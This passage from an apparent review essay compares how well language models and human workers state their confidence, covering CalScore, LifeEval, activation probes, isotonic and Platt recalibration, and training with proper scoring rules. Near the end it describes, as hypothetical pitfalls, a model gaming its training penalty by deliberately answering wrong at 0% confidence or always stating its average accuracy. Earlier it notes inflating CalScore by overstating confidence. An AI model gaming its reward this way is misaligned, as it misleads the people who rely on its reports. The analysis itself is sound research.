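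|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0.9 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| 3 | right | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 4 | right | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Average | | | | 0.025 | −0.21 |

The error is 0.49 without the human weights and 0.61 with them. The mistake at clue 1 counts in full because no team could have corrected it yet, while the right answer at clue 4 gets little credit because most teams already had it.

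On the real questions, GPT-4's stated confidence scored 0.588, GPT-4o's 0.604 and Mistral's 0.881. All six models that Sung and colleagues scored had higher error with the human weights than without them, which they take as a sign that models are poorly calibrated compared with people. But the formula itself produces much of that increase, because the weights shrink the late clues most, and models tend to be right on those clues. Even a model that was right with full confidence at every clue would have an error above zero as soon as any team answered. The players gave no percentages, so there is no human CalScore for comparison.

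A model can also improve its CalScore by overstating its confidence. Without $r$ and the human weights, a model that is right 80% of the time averages $0.8 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.48$ if it reports 80%, and 0.60 if it reports 100%. Under the Brier score, reporting 80% would be better. The evidence in the human players' favor comes from their buzzes, and CalScore adds little to it.

### Estimates before and after the task

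*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, asked for confidence as explicit numbers. The human participants were Americans hired through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, who earned small bonuses for right answers and for accurate estimates of their own scores. They predicted football games and Oscar winners, guessed what rough sketches depicted, and answered two sets of trivia questions, one about popular culture and one about an unnamed university. The university questions used unpublished data, so nobody could look up the answers. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and estimated how many they had got right. For the sketches and trivia, they also did a short practice round and then predicted their score before starting.

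| Task and worker | Right answers | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 sketches** | | | |
| People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 |
| **22 popular-culture questions** | | | |
| People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 |
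| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 |
| **30 university questions** | | | |
| People | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 |

Gemini expected to recognize about half of the 20 sketches, recognized fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognized more than 14. ChatGPT recognized as many sketches as people did and predicted its score more accurately, with an average error of 1.47 sketches, compared with 2.95 for people. When they estimated their scores after the task, ChatGPT's average error rose to 3.67, while people's fell to 2.36.

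*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's news story on the study (Bittel), reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. That fits the sketch results well, but the trivia results are less clear. On the popular-culture questions, people began with a good average estimate and then lowered it to 9.69 out of 22, below what coin-flipping would achieve. Their average error didn't improve on those questions and improved only marginally on the university questions, though it never became significantly worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved on both sets, while Sonnet improved only on popular culture. ChatGPT and Gemini never improved.

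Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from how a task feels, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that models have no such experience. This matters for a tree because a worker reports its confidence after producing the subanswer, when a person may have learned something that a model has not.

On the forecasts, models estimated their own scores more accurately than people did. For the Oscars, Gemini picked 6.13 of nine winners on average, and its estimates also averaged 6.13. Its estimates missed by an average of 0.80 categories, compared with 1.66 for people. For the football games, ChatGPT's estimates missed by 9.4 percentage points on average, and people's by 15.7. With about 15 games a week, even a forecaster who knew their exact long-run success rate would miss by about 10 points by chance. ChatGPT therefore had almost no room to improve, although it made only nine weekly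 forecasts. In Cash and colleagues' 24 comparisons of how far estimates missed across all the tasks, models did better than people in 13, worse in seven and about equally well in four.

### What a hired worker's confidence is worth

The *GRACE* players had an average of 5.5 years of experience in a game that penalizes overconfidence. A system that hires people to answer subquestions is more likely to get workers like the Prolific participants that Cash and colleagues studied. The AUROC of those participants' confidence in single answers was 0.50 on popular culture, 0.52 on football and the university, 0.58 on the Oscars, and 0.79 on the sketches. Their confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well only on the sketches. On popular culture, a parent that used it to choose which subanswers to recheck would have done no better than by choosing at random.

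Most of the models were hardly better than people. In 28 comparisons of discrimination, the models beat people 10 times, lost 4 times and tied 14 times. On popular culture, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 0.65. Many of these questions asked whether a figure was above or below some value, and a worker who is close to guessing on every question has little basis for being more confident in some answers than in others.

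The human figures are based on pooled answers from many people, much like the subanswers an aggregating node gets when each comes from a different worker. When Cash and colleagues calculated AUROC for each person separately and averaged the results, it was higher on all five tasks, rising from 0.52 to 0.62 on football, for instance. One likely reason is that people use the scale differently, so an answer given 80% confidence by a cautious worker is more likely to be correct than one given 80% by a bold worker. Short tests may account for some of the gap, because it can also appear across repeated runs of a single model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's AUROC on popular culture rose from 0.48 to 0.57 when calculated in the same way.

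Research on data labeling is somewhat more favorable to crowd workers. A short review in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) concludes that annotators' confidence scores are usually reliable, though unskilled annotators overestimate themselves. Labeling may resemble the sketch task, in which workers can see the evidence and tell when a drawing is unrecognizable. In *LOUC* (2023), people judged whether items matched, and the more confident annotators tended to be overconfident. The paper proposes adjusting annotators' reported confidence according to their group, which requires some past answers from each annotator.

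*Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* (2017) works out how to weight answers when workers choose among up to four levels of confidence. It assumes that workers accurately perceive their chances of being correct and report them honestly. The participants at Carnegie Mellon had a financial reason to be honest about their total score, yet on trivia their confidence in single answers was close to noise.

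### Comparisons with newer models

The models in these two studies date from 2023 to early 2025. Some models from 2026 state confidence that is much closer to their accuracy. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same portraits that 1,667 adults had judged to be real or AI-generated. Among the 14 models they tested in June 2026, Llama 4 Maverick was the most overconfident, with a mean confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%. Five models released in the following weeks did far better. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for adults in their twenties, and its mean confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy.

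Its discrimination improved less. GPT-5.6 Sol was only 8.5 points more confident when right than when wrong, and the largest difference for any model was 12.4 points. People who rated their own ability higher tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.38. But each person gave only one rating for the whole session, so the ratings can't show whether people knew which answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that humans remain better calibrated, by which they mean that people's mistakes are evenly balanced between calling real faces fake and calling fake ones real, a measure that doesn't involve stated confidence.

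*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a person's confidence, as a percentage, for every answer, but the data come from a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. On 200 multiple-choice questions, the volunteer's Brier score was 0.105. The best two of 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

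The volunteer and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly tied for the best score, although the volunteer was right on 70.5% of the questions and Gemini on 82.7%. If each had reported that average as their confidence in every answer, they would have scored 0.208 and 0.143. Judging questions individually improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10 and Gemini's by 0.04. The gap arose partly because a quarter of the questions, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day, were unanswerable without having been there. The strongest models reported 25% confidence on these but guessed right much more often.

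Overconfidence remains severe on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a frontier model how likely it was to resolve each of a set of mathematical conjectures, and then had it try. For the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its mean estimate was 61.7% and it resolved 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, almost four times the 0.092 it would have received by estimating 10.3% for every conjecture. The study has no human comparison, and mathematicians might also misjudge which open problems they can solve.

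### Knowledge of oneself or of the question

A model that reports 90% confidence on one subanswer and 40% on another may be assessing its own ability, or it may only be responding to signs that the second question is hard, which any other model could also detect. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They define individuated metacognition as a model's capacity to assess its own ability on a particular question, without attempting it, beyond what a signal shared by all models can explain.

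Moran and Whiting gave 20 models, among them GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from six benchmarks. Each model said yes or no to whether it could answer a question, and also attempted it. The test compares two models on questions where one said yes and the other said no. If their confidence reflects knowledge of themselves, the model that said yes should do better. They measured this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in results. It averaged 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

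Even this small correlation disappeared in comparisons between models of similar accuracy. A stronger model that answers yes more often will be right in many of these disagreements, even if it has no information specific to the question. On most of the knowledge benchmarks, the models largely agreed on which questions looked hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes.

One set of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, with an average τ of 0.072, but models trained to reason at length were solving the problems while deciding whether they could. Moran and Whiting treat this as a confound because they were looking for self-knowledge that doesn't depend on an attempt. Confidence based on an attempt would be welcome in a decomposition tree, where the worker has already tried to answer when it reports its confidence. The negative result matters more when a parent is choosing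 which worker should get a subquestion.

Moran and Whiting also asked a model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used its share of yes answers to predict whether it would be right. They compared this with the average of single answers from all the models. Across seven pairings of a model with a benchmark, the group's average was the better predictor in six and tied in the other. On general-knowledge questions, the AUROC for predicting whether Claude 3 Haiku would be right was 0.62 using its own repeated answers and 0.75 using the group's average. To predict whether Haiku can handle a subquestion, a parent would do better to poll other models than to ask Haiku repeatedly.

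The models' written reasoning contained some of the missing information. A simple classifier based on the question and on counts of features in the reasoning, such as "maybe" and "wait", beat the repeated yes-or-no answers on three of the six benchmarks. On legal questions its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the model's own answers.

A yes-or-no answer hides degrees of confidence that a finer scale might have revealed. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), a review, attributes some of the disagreement about whether models know their limits to differences in how researchers measure confidence. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, used percentages and got a more favorable result. GPT-4.1 nano chose between two diagnoses for invented patients, and its confidence was higher when it was right, even after Nazzal adjusted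 for how strongly the evidence favored one diagnosis. But the model made only seven mistakes in 108 scored trials, and five of them came from a single group of three cases, each shown three times. This is too little evidence to overturn a result from 20 models, and the study didn't test whether the confidence was specific to that model.

If Moran and Whiting are right, a model's confidence can help a parent choose which subanswers to recheck, because it tends to be lower on hard subquestions, where mistakes are most likely. It is a poor guide for choosing between two models' conflicting subanswers to the same subquestion, because both models' confidence reflects the same difficulty, and the more confident model may just tend to report higher numbers. Moran and Whiting did not test people, so their results don't show that human workers would do better.

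None of these studies put human and model workers in the same decomposition tree and passed their confidence upward. Cash and colleagues' results give some indication of whether people and models would catch each other's mistakes. On the sketches, people's accuracy and ChatGPT's had a correlation of 0.87 across words, so a person checking ChatGPT would have struggled with the same drawings. On the popular-culture questions, no model's accuracy was significantly correlated with people's, though the models mostly resembled one another. A human check would be closer to independent on those questions, but people were right only 52% of the time, and their confidence didn't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

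## Stated confidence in language models and its correction

If a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how hard a question looks, a parent needs to know how closely that confidence follows the question's actual difficulty. Michael and colleagues, whose eleven models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, built a test called LifeEval to measure this. LifeEval repeats one question and varies only its difficulty, whereas their other question sets also vary in subject and format.

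The model learns the sex of an American and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The life tables of the US Social Security Administration supply the correct probability. For a guess $k$ with a margin of $r$ years, about a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, it is

$$p(k,r \mid a,s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

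where $S_i$ is the chance of living to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. Suppose the guess is 85 with a margin of one year, and half of the people in question live to 84. If 8% of those who reach 84 die at that age, and 9% and 10% do so at 85 and 86, the guess is right with probability 0.500 × 0.08 + 0.460 × 0.09 + 0.419 × 0.10, or about 0.12.

Scoring against this probability removes luck from the result. The team had planned to mark each guess right or wrong, and switched to this method after preregistering the study. This method also gives an exact measure of difficulty, which is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is right. The GRACE trivia tournament also varied difficulty, by adding clues, but nobody can calculate how much easier each clue makes a question.

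On the hardest questions, which had a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence was 34.2% and their chance of being right was 9.6%. On the easiest, which had a margin of 20 years, stated confidence was 80.5% and the chance of being right was 92.0%. The chance of being right rose by 82 percentage points between the hardest and easiest questions, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

| LifeEval results | Mean confidence | Mean chance of being right | ECE | Hard–easy slope |
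|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The last column shows how many points of overconfidence each extra point of difficulty adds. Nearly all the models guessed ages about as well as anyone could, so a slope of 0 means that confidence fell as much as the chance of being right did. A slope of 1 means that confidence did not change with difficulty, as with Claude Haiku 3. The models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated than the chat models. They may also have been better in other ways, but DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 were trained from the same base model, and R1's ECE was a quarter of V3's.

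LifeEval may make reasoning models look better calibrated than they are. The prompt states the margin, so a model that remembers some of the life tables can work out a probability. A worker looking up a wall height has no similar data on how often it makes mistakes.

### How noise produces the hard–easy effect

*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) calls the hard–easy effect the most consistent finding in laboratory research on human overconfidence. In *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), participants attempted one task at three levels of difficulty. They underestimated their chances at the first level, where 87% succeeded, and overestimated them at the two harder levels, even when they had just passed the first.

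Michael and colleagues favor a simple explanation of overconfidence, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Suppose a worker gets equal numbers of easy questions, which it answers correctly 90% of the time, and hard ones, which it answers correctly 50% of the time. Its impression of which kind it has is right three times in four. Of the questions that seem easy, three quarters are easy, so the worker is right on 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of them. On those that seem hard, it is right 60% of the time. If it reports these two figures as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated.

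If we sort the same answers by their real difficulty, confidence on the easy questions averages 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%, although the worker is right 90% of the time. On the hard ones, confidence averages 65%, although the worker is right half the time. The worker is underconfident by 15 points on easy questions and overconfident by 15 on hard ones, even though it doesn't have any bias.

Noise of this sort can't be the whole explanation for models. The errors in the example cancel out, but the chat models were overconfident on LifeEval by 14 points on average. The models could also read the margin in the prompt, so they had less reason than the imaginary worker to mistake a hard question for an easy one. Michael and colleagues suggest another cause, that a worker may lack relevant facts without knowing it.

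### Models compared with people

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that models' stated confidence varies even less with difficulty than people's does. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. GPT-4o answered 94.8% of the high-school biology questions correctly, with an ECE of 2.9 points, and 35.0% of the expert chemistry questions, with an ECE of 48.5 points. If GPT-4o was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence on expert chemistry was still about 84%, only 10 points or so lower than on high-school biology, while its accuracy was 60 points lower.

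The human data in the comparison came from a 2008 study by Don Moore and Paul Healy. The study's original questions were unavailable, so the models answered different ones, which may explain part of the difference between people and models. All three models are also chat models from 2024, the kind that did badly on LifeEval. The reasoning models' results on LifeEval suggest that not all language models respond weakly to difficulty.

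If language models state high confidence regardless of their accuracy, that would explain the older results. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven small models on two sets of questions. Their accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%, but their median stated confidence was always between 80% and 100%. The larger models were better calibrated mainly because they were more accurate, while their stated confidence was about the same as that of the smaller models.

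Xu and colleagues reduced overconfidence by separating the estimate from the answers. In one condition, the model answered ten questions and estimated how many it had got right. In the other, it read the ten questions and estimated how many it could answer, and answered them in a separate prompt. On expert physics, the separation cut Claude's ECE from 65.0 points to 16.7. But it could worsen calibration on easy questions. For college biology, Llama's ECE rose from 5.0 to 17.1 and Claude's from 7.9 to 17.1. Some of the benefit therefore came from lower confidence on all questions. A parent also can't use a single estimate for ten questions to decide which answers to recheck.

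### Splitting a question can spoil a correction

The imaginary worker with the noisy impressions was perfectly calibrated on a mix of easy and hard questions. If it receives only easy questions from a decomposition tree, it will still report 80% or 60% confidence, but it will be right 90% of the time in both cases. Decomposition changes the mix of questions by design, so calibration measured on whole questions may not hold for their parts.

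A correction fitted on whole questions can fail in the same way. Suppose the school district checks a model's past answers to whole questions and finds that only 60% of those given at 80% confidence were right, so it corrects every future "80%" to 60%. It then starts splitting each question into four easy leaves, on which answers given at 80% are right 95% of the time. If mistakes are independent and all four leaves must be right, the corrected figures give a 0.60⁴ = 0.13 chance of success, while the true chance is 0.95⁴ = 0.81. The uncorrected figures would have given 0.80⁴ = 0.41, which is closer to the truth. Because the corrected estimate is too low, the district will redo many sound trees.

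Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured this kind of failure. They used two sets of arithmetic word problems, GSM8K and the harder GSMHard, on which Llama-3.1-8B was right 82.4% and 35.0% of the time. They fitted a correction on one set and applied it to the other:

| Change in ECE | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on hard problems, used on easier ones | +0.189 | +0.242 |
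| Fitted on easier problems, used on hard ones | −0.209 | −0.034 |

On the easier problems, Llama's ECE was 0.166 with no correction, about 0.36 with the correction fitted to the hard problems, and 0.056 with one fitted to the easier problems. The asymmetry makes sense if models are overconfident on all questions but more so on hard ones. A correction learned on easy problems would then lower confidence too little on harder questions, which would still help, while one learned on hard problems would lower it far too much on easier questions. The second case matters for decomposition trees, which are supposed to make questions easier.

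This experiment measured confidence as the average token probability of the final answer, not as a number the model stated. Shen got a related result with stated confidence. For each of five models, he chose a confidence threshold that kept errors to 20% of the accepted answers on school science questions. When he used the same thresholds on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, every model's error rate exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

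A correction fitted to one worker may not carry over to another. When Ma and colleagues applied Qwen's correction for GSM8K to Llama's answers on the same problems, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.458. A tree that mixes models needs a separate correction for each model, fitted on subquestions like those the model will receive.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal state might predict its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can fit a weighted sum of these numbers, known as a linear probe, to predict something of interest. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked models each question 50 times to measure how often they answered correctly, then fitted a probe to predict that rate. In Qwen2.5-7B,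 the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

They fitted a second probe to predict stated confidence. Its weights were almost unrelated to those of the first, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. The model's stated confidence thus appears to depend on something other than the activations that track its accuracy. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, related measures of the two directions had a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in one response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the activations associated with high confidence tended to oppose those associated with accuracy.

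This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that separate prompts reduce overconfidence, but it seems to conflict with the good results of reasoning models on LifeEval. However, Miao and Ungar used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that had no special training in reasoning. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared confidence stated together with the answer and confidence given in response to a second prompt. For DeepSeek Flash, the AUROC was 0.956 when confidence was stated with the answer and 0.920 with a second prompt. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 0.937 and 0.959. With only 99 trivia questions and nine or fewer errors per model, neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better. The high AUROC values do suggest that stated confidence can separate correct answers from wrong ones well in current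 models, at least on trivia.

It is also unclear how much unused information models have. A probe learns from labeled answers, while the model states its confidence without them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to predict whether Gemma 3 27B's answers to multiple-choice factual questions were right. It reached an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 they got from token probabilities. The activations just before the answer could predict both stated confidence and token probability, and they contained information that each of those measures left out. But this richer signal did little to predict which answers were correct.

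Miao and Ungar corrected the model's stated confidence by shifting its activations, a technique called steering, until the model stated a number that matched their probe's estimate of accuracy. This reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The correction could in principle also improve discrimination, because the probe's estimate doesn't come from the stated number. The method requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell their models through an interface don't usually give.

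### Components that raise the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. Two models with 3 billion parameters answered factual questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When a model was wrong but confident, the researchers replaced its answer in the transcript with the correct one, changed nothing else, and asked for the rating again. They concentrated on cases in which the model rated the correct answer much lower than its own wrong one.

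They compared the activations in the two versions and traced the inflated ratings to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. The connections involved made up less than 0.6% of those in each model, but cutting them removed 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones in these cases. Largely the same components were involved across different sets of questions, so the inflation seems to be a general tendency of the model rather than specific to one subject.

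Steering these components lowered overconfidence on the whole question set. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama-3.2-3B's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020 at the setting that lowered it most. A slightly weaker setting gave a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146 compared with 0.161. The answers were the same at both settings, so the stronger setting almost certainly made the confidence figures worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The weaker setting would therefore be better for a parent that has to choose which subanswers to recheck.

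### The answer scale and the wording of the request

Part of the problem is the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on the usual scale from 0 to 100 and found that they used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values. The three most common values covered 78% to 92% of each model's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct. If a parent receives ten subanswers from such a model, about seven will typically be marked 100, and the scores won't distinguish the wrong ones among them.

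Dai and Wang found that models rated their confidence better on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. They measured metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well it could do so given the model's ability at the task. A value of 1 means that no information is lost. The 0–20 scale raised efficiency from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini, and every other model improved too. A 0–5 scale was the worst of the five scales they tried. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't make the models spread out their ratings, as they kept choosing numbers near the top.

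The wording of the request also affects stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues held each answer fixed and asked for confidence again in two equivalent ways, one of which asked for the probability of being *wrong*. Stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. Xu and colleagues found that a model told to play an expert stated more confidence than one told to play a layman, although their accuracy was similar. Telling a worker "you are an expert surveyor" could therefore raise its confidence without improving its measurements.

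Some small models don't reliably give a confidence figure. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) could extract one from fewer than 5% of Mistral-7B's responses on three of five question sets with one prompt, although other prompts usually worked. They also found severe overconfidence on the hardest questions. On MMLU-Pro, five small models were right only 16% to 29% of the time, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

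### Isotonic recalibration

An operator who can't change the model can still correct its numbers. Isotonic recalibration learns a table that replaces each stated figure with the accuracy observed at that figure, on the condition that a higher stated figure never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose the school district has checked 100 subanswers from one worker:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed accuracy | Corrected confidence |
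|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 64% |
| 90% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 64% |
| 95% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 20 | 18 | 90% | 90% |

The method sorts the answers by stated confidence and calculates the accuracy at each level. It then pools neighboring levels if the one with higher confidence has lower accuracy. Here, answers given at 90% were right less often than those given at 80%, so the method pools the two levels, which gives 32 right out of 50, or 64%. It keeps pooling until accuracy never falls as confidence rises. In this case, the table is finished after one pooling, with accuracies of 50%, 64%, 75% and 90%. From then on, the parent reads "100%" as 90% and "90%" as 64%.

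The worker's mean confidence in this example is 89%, and 70 of the 100 answers are right. Treating each stated level as a bin gives an ECE of 0.19. After the correction, ECE is 0 on these 100 answers and will usually be somewhat higher on new ones. The method finds the non-decreasing function $f$ that minimizes the squared error $\sum_i (f(c_i)-y_i)^2$ over the labeled answers.

Kumaran and colleagues applied the correction to four models. They turned questions from SimpleQA, a difficult set of factual questions, into multiple choice, and had each model rate its confidence in its own answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They fitted the correction on 1,000 questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

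| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after recalibration | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

Expected calibration error fell from 0.16–0.27 to 0.032 or less. The study's text gives the corrected range as 0.005 to 0.032, although its table lists 0.001 for GPT-4o. Most of the miscalibration was thus in the scale of the models' stated confidence and could be corrected with 1,000 labeled answers.

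This does little to help a parent find mistakes, as the AUROC column shows. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions, and its stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. An accurate correction for such a model must therefore give most answers a confidence near 64%. The parent can then estimate well how many subanswers are wrong but has almost no idea which ones. For these models, token probabilities were a better guide to which answers were wrong.

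### Why recalibration can't add discrimination

AUROC depends only on which of two answers has the higher confidence. If a correction $g$ is strictly increasing, then $g(c_i) > g(c_j)$ exactly when $c_i > c_j$. The correction therefore doesn't change any comparison between a right and a wrong answer, or the AUROC. Shen proves this, and also that such a correction doesn't change the tradeoffs available to a parent between accepting more answers and making fewer mistakes.

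Isotonic recalibration is not strictly increasing, because pooling turns different figures into equal ones. It never reverses the order of two answers and can't separate two answers with the same stated figure, but pooling can change AUROC slightly. In the district's example, it raises AUROC from 0.64 to 0.65 on the labeled answers because the two pooled levels were in the wrong order. On new answers, pooling may erase a real difference that did not show up in the sample. In Shen's experiments, isotonic recalibration reduced about 20 distinct confidence levels to about five on average, and sometimes to one.

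Shen therefore prefers Platt scaling, which keeps different confidence levels distinct. It converts each confidence to log-odds, multiplies by one constant, adds another, and converts back. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, only multiplies, so it can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. It fails on a model that always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time. This limitation sets a minimum error, and temperature scaling came within a percentage point of that minimum in eight of Shen's 22 combinations of model and question set.

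### How much labeled data a correction needs

Ma and colleagues got large improvements from as few as 50 labeled examples, but needed more on the easier problem sets. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only two or three mistakes in 50 answers, too few to show which confidence levels they occur at. Easy subquestions therefore need more checked answers than hard ones, although each answer may be easier to check.

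Correction can also slightly worsen stated confidence that is already well calibrated. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the results of isotonic recalibration for three models on seven sets of questions. Recalibration lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence in 19 of the 21 cases, often by a lot. In the two exceptions, ECE had started below 0.02, and in one of them it rose from 0.005 to 0.026.

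A correction for stated confidence needs accurate labels of which answers were right. Meyer and colleagues inspected the answers that automatic marking had counted as wrong and found that 4 of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and 3 of Claude's 12 were correct. One of these answers named the character "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell". A correct answer given with high confidence but marked wrong looks exactly like overconfidence, and a correction fitted to such marks will lead the parent to distrust good answers.

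A guarantee is harder for a parent to get than an estimate. Shen used 200 labeled questions to look for a threshold above which, with 95% certainty, no more than 20% of a model's answers would be wrong. He found one in only three of the 22 combinations, and in none when he lowered the limit to 10%. The guarantee also assumes that later questions come from the same source as the labeled ones. That assumption fails if the district fits the threshold on whole questions and uses it on leaves.

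### Training models to state better numbers

Recalibration adjusts a confidence score after the model has produced it, while training can change how the model produces it. Common training methods may have made overconfidence worse. Michael and colleagues note that if people prefer answers that sound sure, training on human feedback may teach models to express more confidence. Miao and Ungar attribute some of the crowding of scores near the top of the scale to this kind of training.

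The remedy is to reward the model with a proper scoring rule, meaning one that, like the Brier score, favors honest reports. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$ and it states $c$, its expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is zero when $c = p$, so the score penalizes both overconfidence and underconfidence. The second term doesn't depend on the confidence the model states.

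If this penalty were the only reward, a model could avoid it completely by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. One solution is to add a point for a right answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for an honest report is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, while a deliberate mistake earns nothing.

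Miao and Ungar mention work that fine-tunes models with proper scoring rules and work that builds confidence into the reward for reinforcement learning. Other researchers train a model to state its sample agreement, which doesn't require marked answers. All of these methods could improve discrimination, because the model can learn to use information that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

A model can also lower its training penalty in an easier way, by learning to state its average accuracy every time. If it is right 60% of the time and always states 95%, its average penalty is 0.36. Always stating 60% lowers this to 0.24 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also notes, such a constant has an ECE of zero, so a low ECE after training doesn't prove success unless AUROC has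 improved too. A constant learned on whole questions would also be wrong on easy leaves, as would a correction fitted to whole questions.

### Feedback for people

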